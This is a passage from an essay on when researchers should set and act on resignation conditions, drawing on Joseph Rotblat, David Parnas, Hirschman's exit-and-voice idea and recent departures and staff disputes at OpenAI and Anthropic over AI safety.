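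Vaccination is a one-off act, like resignation, but it takes a few minutes, whereas resigning can mean giving up a career. Plans seem to help most when people already want to do something and would otherwise forget or put it off. A researcher is unlikely to forget to resign, but she may fail to notice that the time has come, because companies often change gradually. A plan that clearly states when she should resign could plausibly help her notice. The research gives much less reason to think that she would then resign.

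### Rotblat and the German bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised while still in Poland that nuclear fission might make a bomb possible. According to Lizka, he asked his mentor, Ludwik Wertenstein, what to do. Wertenstein found no error in the physics and said only that he would not work on such a thing. Germany then invaded Poland, trapping Rotblat's wife there. In November 1939 Rotblat proposed research on a bomb to his superior in Liverpool, because he had come to think that if the Germans might build one, the best way to keep them from using it was to be able to threaten retaliation.

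Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay on leaving the project, describes a dinner that March at which its director, General Leslie Groves, said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt this betrayed an ally, but he stayed. In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he could already see that his presence wasn't really justified, but couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

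Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. When he asked why they stayed, they most often said they wanted to find out whether the theory was right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide how to use their work. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he said many changed their minds about using the bomb after hearing how cruelly Japan treated its prisoners.

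The scientists who cited Japan may have had a good reason, since a quick end to that war could have saved many lives. But a physicist who had written in 1943 "I'm here because Germany may build the bomb first" would have noticed that his reason had changed. He could then have asked himself whether he would have joined for the new one.

Rotblat had settled beforehand why he would work on the bomb, but he seems to have recognised only in 1944 what should make him stop. Even with a clear reason, he was unsure when to leave, and he stayed about nine months after Groves's remark. Lizka suspects that he found it easier to leave because he had thought the question through before joining. She also mentions that he was less absorbed in life at Los Alamos than most, and often talked with Niels Bohr, who feared an arms race. We can't tell from one man's case which of these mattered. Rotblat wrote 40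 years later that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

### Parnas and the missile shield

In May 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas joined a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The panel paid $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June.

Parnas submitted eight short essays with his letter, later published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He argued that large programs become reliable only after people test them in realistic conditions and fix what goes wrong. Nobody could test the strategic defense software realistically before a nuclear attack, and an attack would leave no time to fix it. He concluded that nobody could ever be confident that the system would work.

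Parnas told the New York Times that he reached this view after the panel's first meeting and some thought about the problem (Mohr 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*). James Offutt, of the programme, replied that it was a research effort and that simulations could provide realistic tests. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* said Parnas had acted too hastily.

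Parnas recognised his reason for leaving after he joined the panel, and none of these accounts mentions a condition he had set beforehand. However, he already had a standard from more than 20 years of software research. He hadn't devised it for this panel, so nobody could easily accuse him of tailoring it to the result. He also left within two months, before he had much time to get used to the money.

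In the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) says he expected to lose all his military contracts at once when he resigned, but didn't. He also recalls scientists who knew that Reagan's missile shield wasn't realistic telling him, "but it is good for my laboratory".

### Departures from AI companies

Under the exit agreements that OpenAI used until May 2024, former employees who criticised the company could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AI as capable as people. He refused to sign, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from their promise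 not to criticise it.

Nine months of savings won't help much if the penalty for leaving is $1.7 million, so an employee should read the exit terms when she writes her condition for resigning. Preferably, she should read them before she accepts the job, when she has more power to change them.

Jan Leike, who resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders for quite some time before they reached a breaking point. He seems to have recognised his limit when he reached it, rather than setting it in advance.

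Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 looks similar. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he left after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which makes his warnings more credible, though he still held shares in his previous employer, OpenAI. He told Mills that he had *not* seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he feared the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later, so if he had followed a rule to resign only after seeing a breach, he would have stayed.

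That doesn't show that he was wrong to go. A breach may come too late to be useful, and Coxon was also worried that AI models were getting harder to monitor. In a post quoted in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he asked other researchers whether they wanted to start a superintelligent training run "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". A researcher who didn't want to could turn this into a condition by writing down which run she would refuse to work on and what evidence of understanding would change her mind.

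Late that November, Axios reported on disputes inside OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen anonymous sources. Some staff thought the companies' unreleased models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarises the report, saying that some believed AI had crossed a critical threshold and all new training should stop, while others thought people would always be able to control it. Several doubted that management took safety seriously (Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*). A researcher who says in November that AI has crossed a threshold is more persuasive if she can show that she defined the threshold in writing in January.

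Anthropic announced its training delay six days later, so staff pressure might have helped. But the company had already disclosed a delay in October, before the Axios report.

Few researchers seem to have published the conditions under which they would resign and later acted on them. People who keep their conditions private leave no public record, so we can't compare those who set conditions with those who didn't.

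### Does leaving waste influence?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving (exit) or by staying and complaining (voice). He warned that those who care most about quality may leave first, which removes the people most likely to complain. If three of Larkfield's ten safety staff would refuse to approve a doubtful test, and all three resign, nobody is left to refuse the next one. Their replacements may also not mind working for a company that ignores its limit.

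This objection applies most strongly to safety staff. Coxon worked on pretraining, so his departure took skilled labour away from building more powerful models, though a company as rich as Anthropic could presumably replace him.

Hirschman also thought that complaints carry more weight when the person making them might leave. He thought that officials in the Johnson administration who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed on had weakened their influence by being reluctant to resign. James Thomson, a former official, called this the "effectiveness trap", in which people keep quiet about today's decision so that they will have influence over the next one. They can use the same excuse at every decision, so an employee who plans to stay for her influence should write down what evidence would show that she has it.

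Counting the decisions she changes is a slow way to check whether she has as much influence as she thinks. Suppose she believes she has a 20% chance of changing each of Larkfield's quarterly release decisions. Even if she is right, she has a 26% chance of changing none of the first six, and about a 7% chance of changing none of the first 12, which would take three years. She could watch for earlier signs instead, such as whether the executives answer her objections in writing or pay for the tests she asks for.

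Some people can speak up effectively only after they leave. Richard Ruquist left a Star Wars contractor in 1987 so that he could criticise the programme in public (Ruquist 1988, *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars*). Rotblat's departure did not let him speak out at the time. The chief of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody his reason, so he let colleagues think he was worried about his wife.

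An employee who stays can also criticize the company publicly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's criticism may have carried more weight inside the company because he still worked there.

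Employees could also act together. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a public pledge to stop work on advancing AI for a set number of months, which takes effect only if enough people at every leading lab sign. Nobody would have to stop alone, and no lab would fall behind because its staff were more cautious. Signatories could return to work afterwards, whereas resigning ends an employee's bargaining power, as a commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* points out. Another commenter on that post doubts that many staff would give up their unvested stock options.

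In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 staff signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought back Sam Altman. Altman returned within days. Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, and Altman's return protected a planned sale of their shares, whereas staff who threatened to leave over safety would usually be putting their own money at risk.
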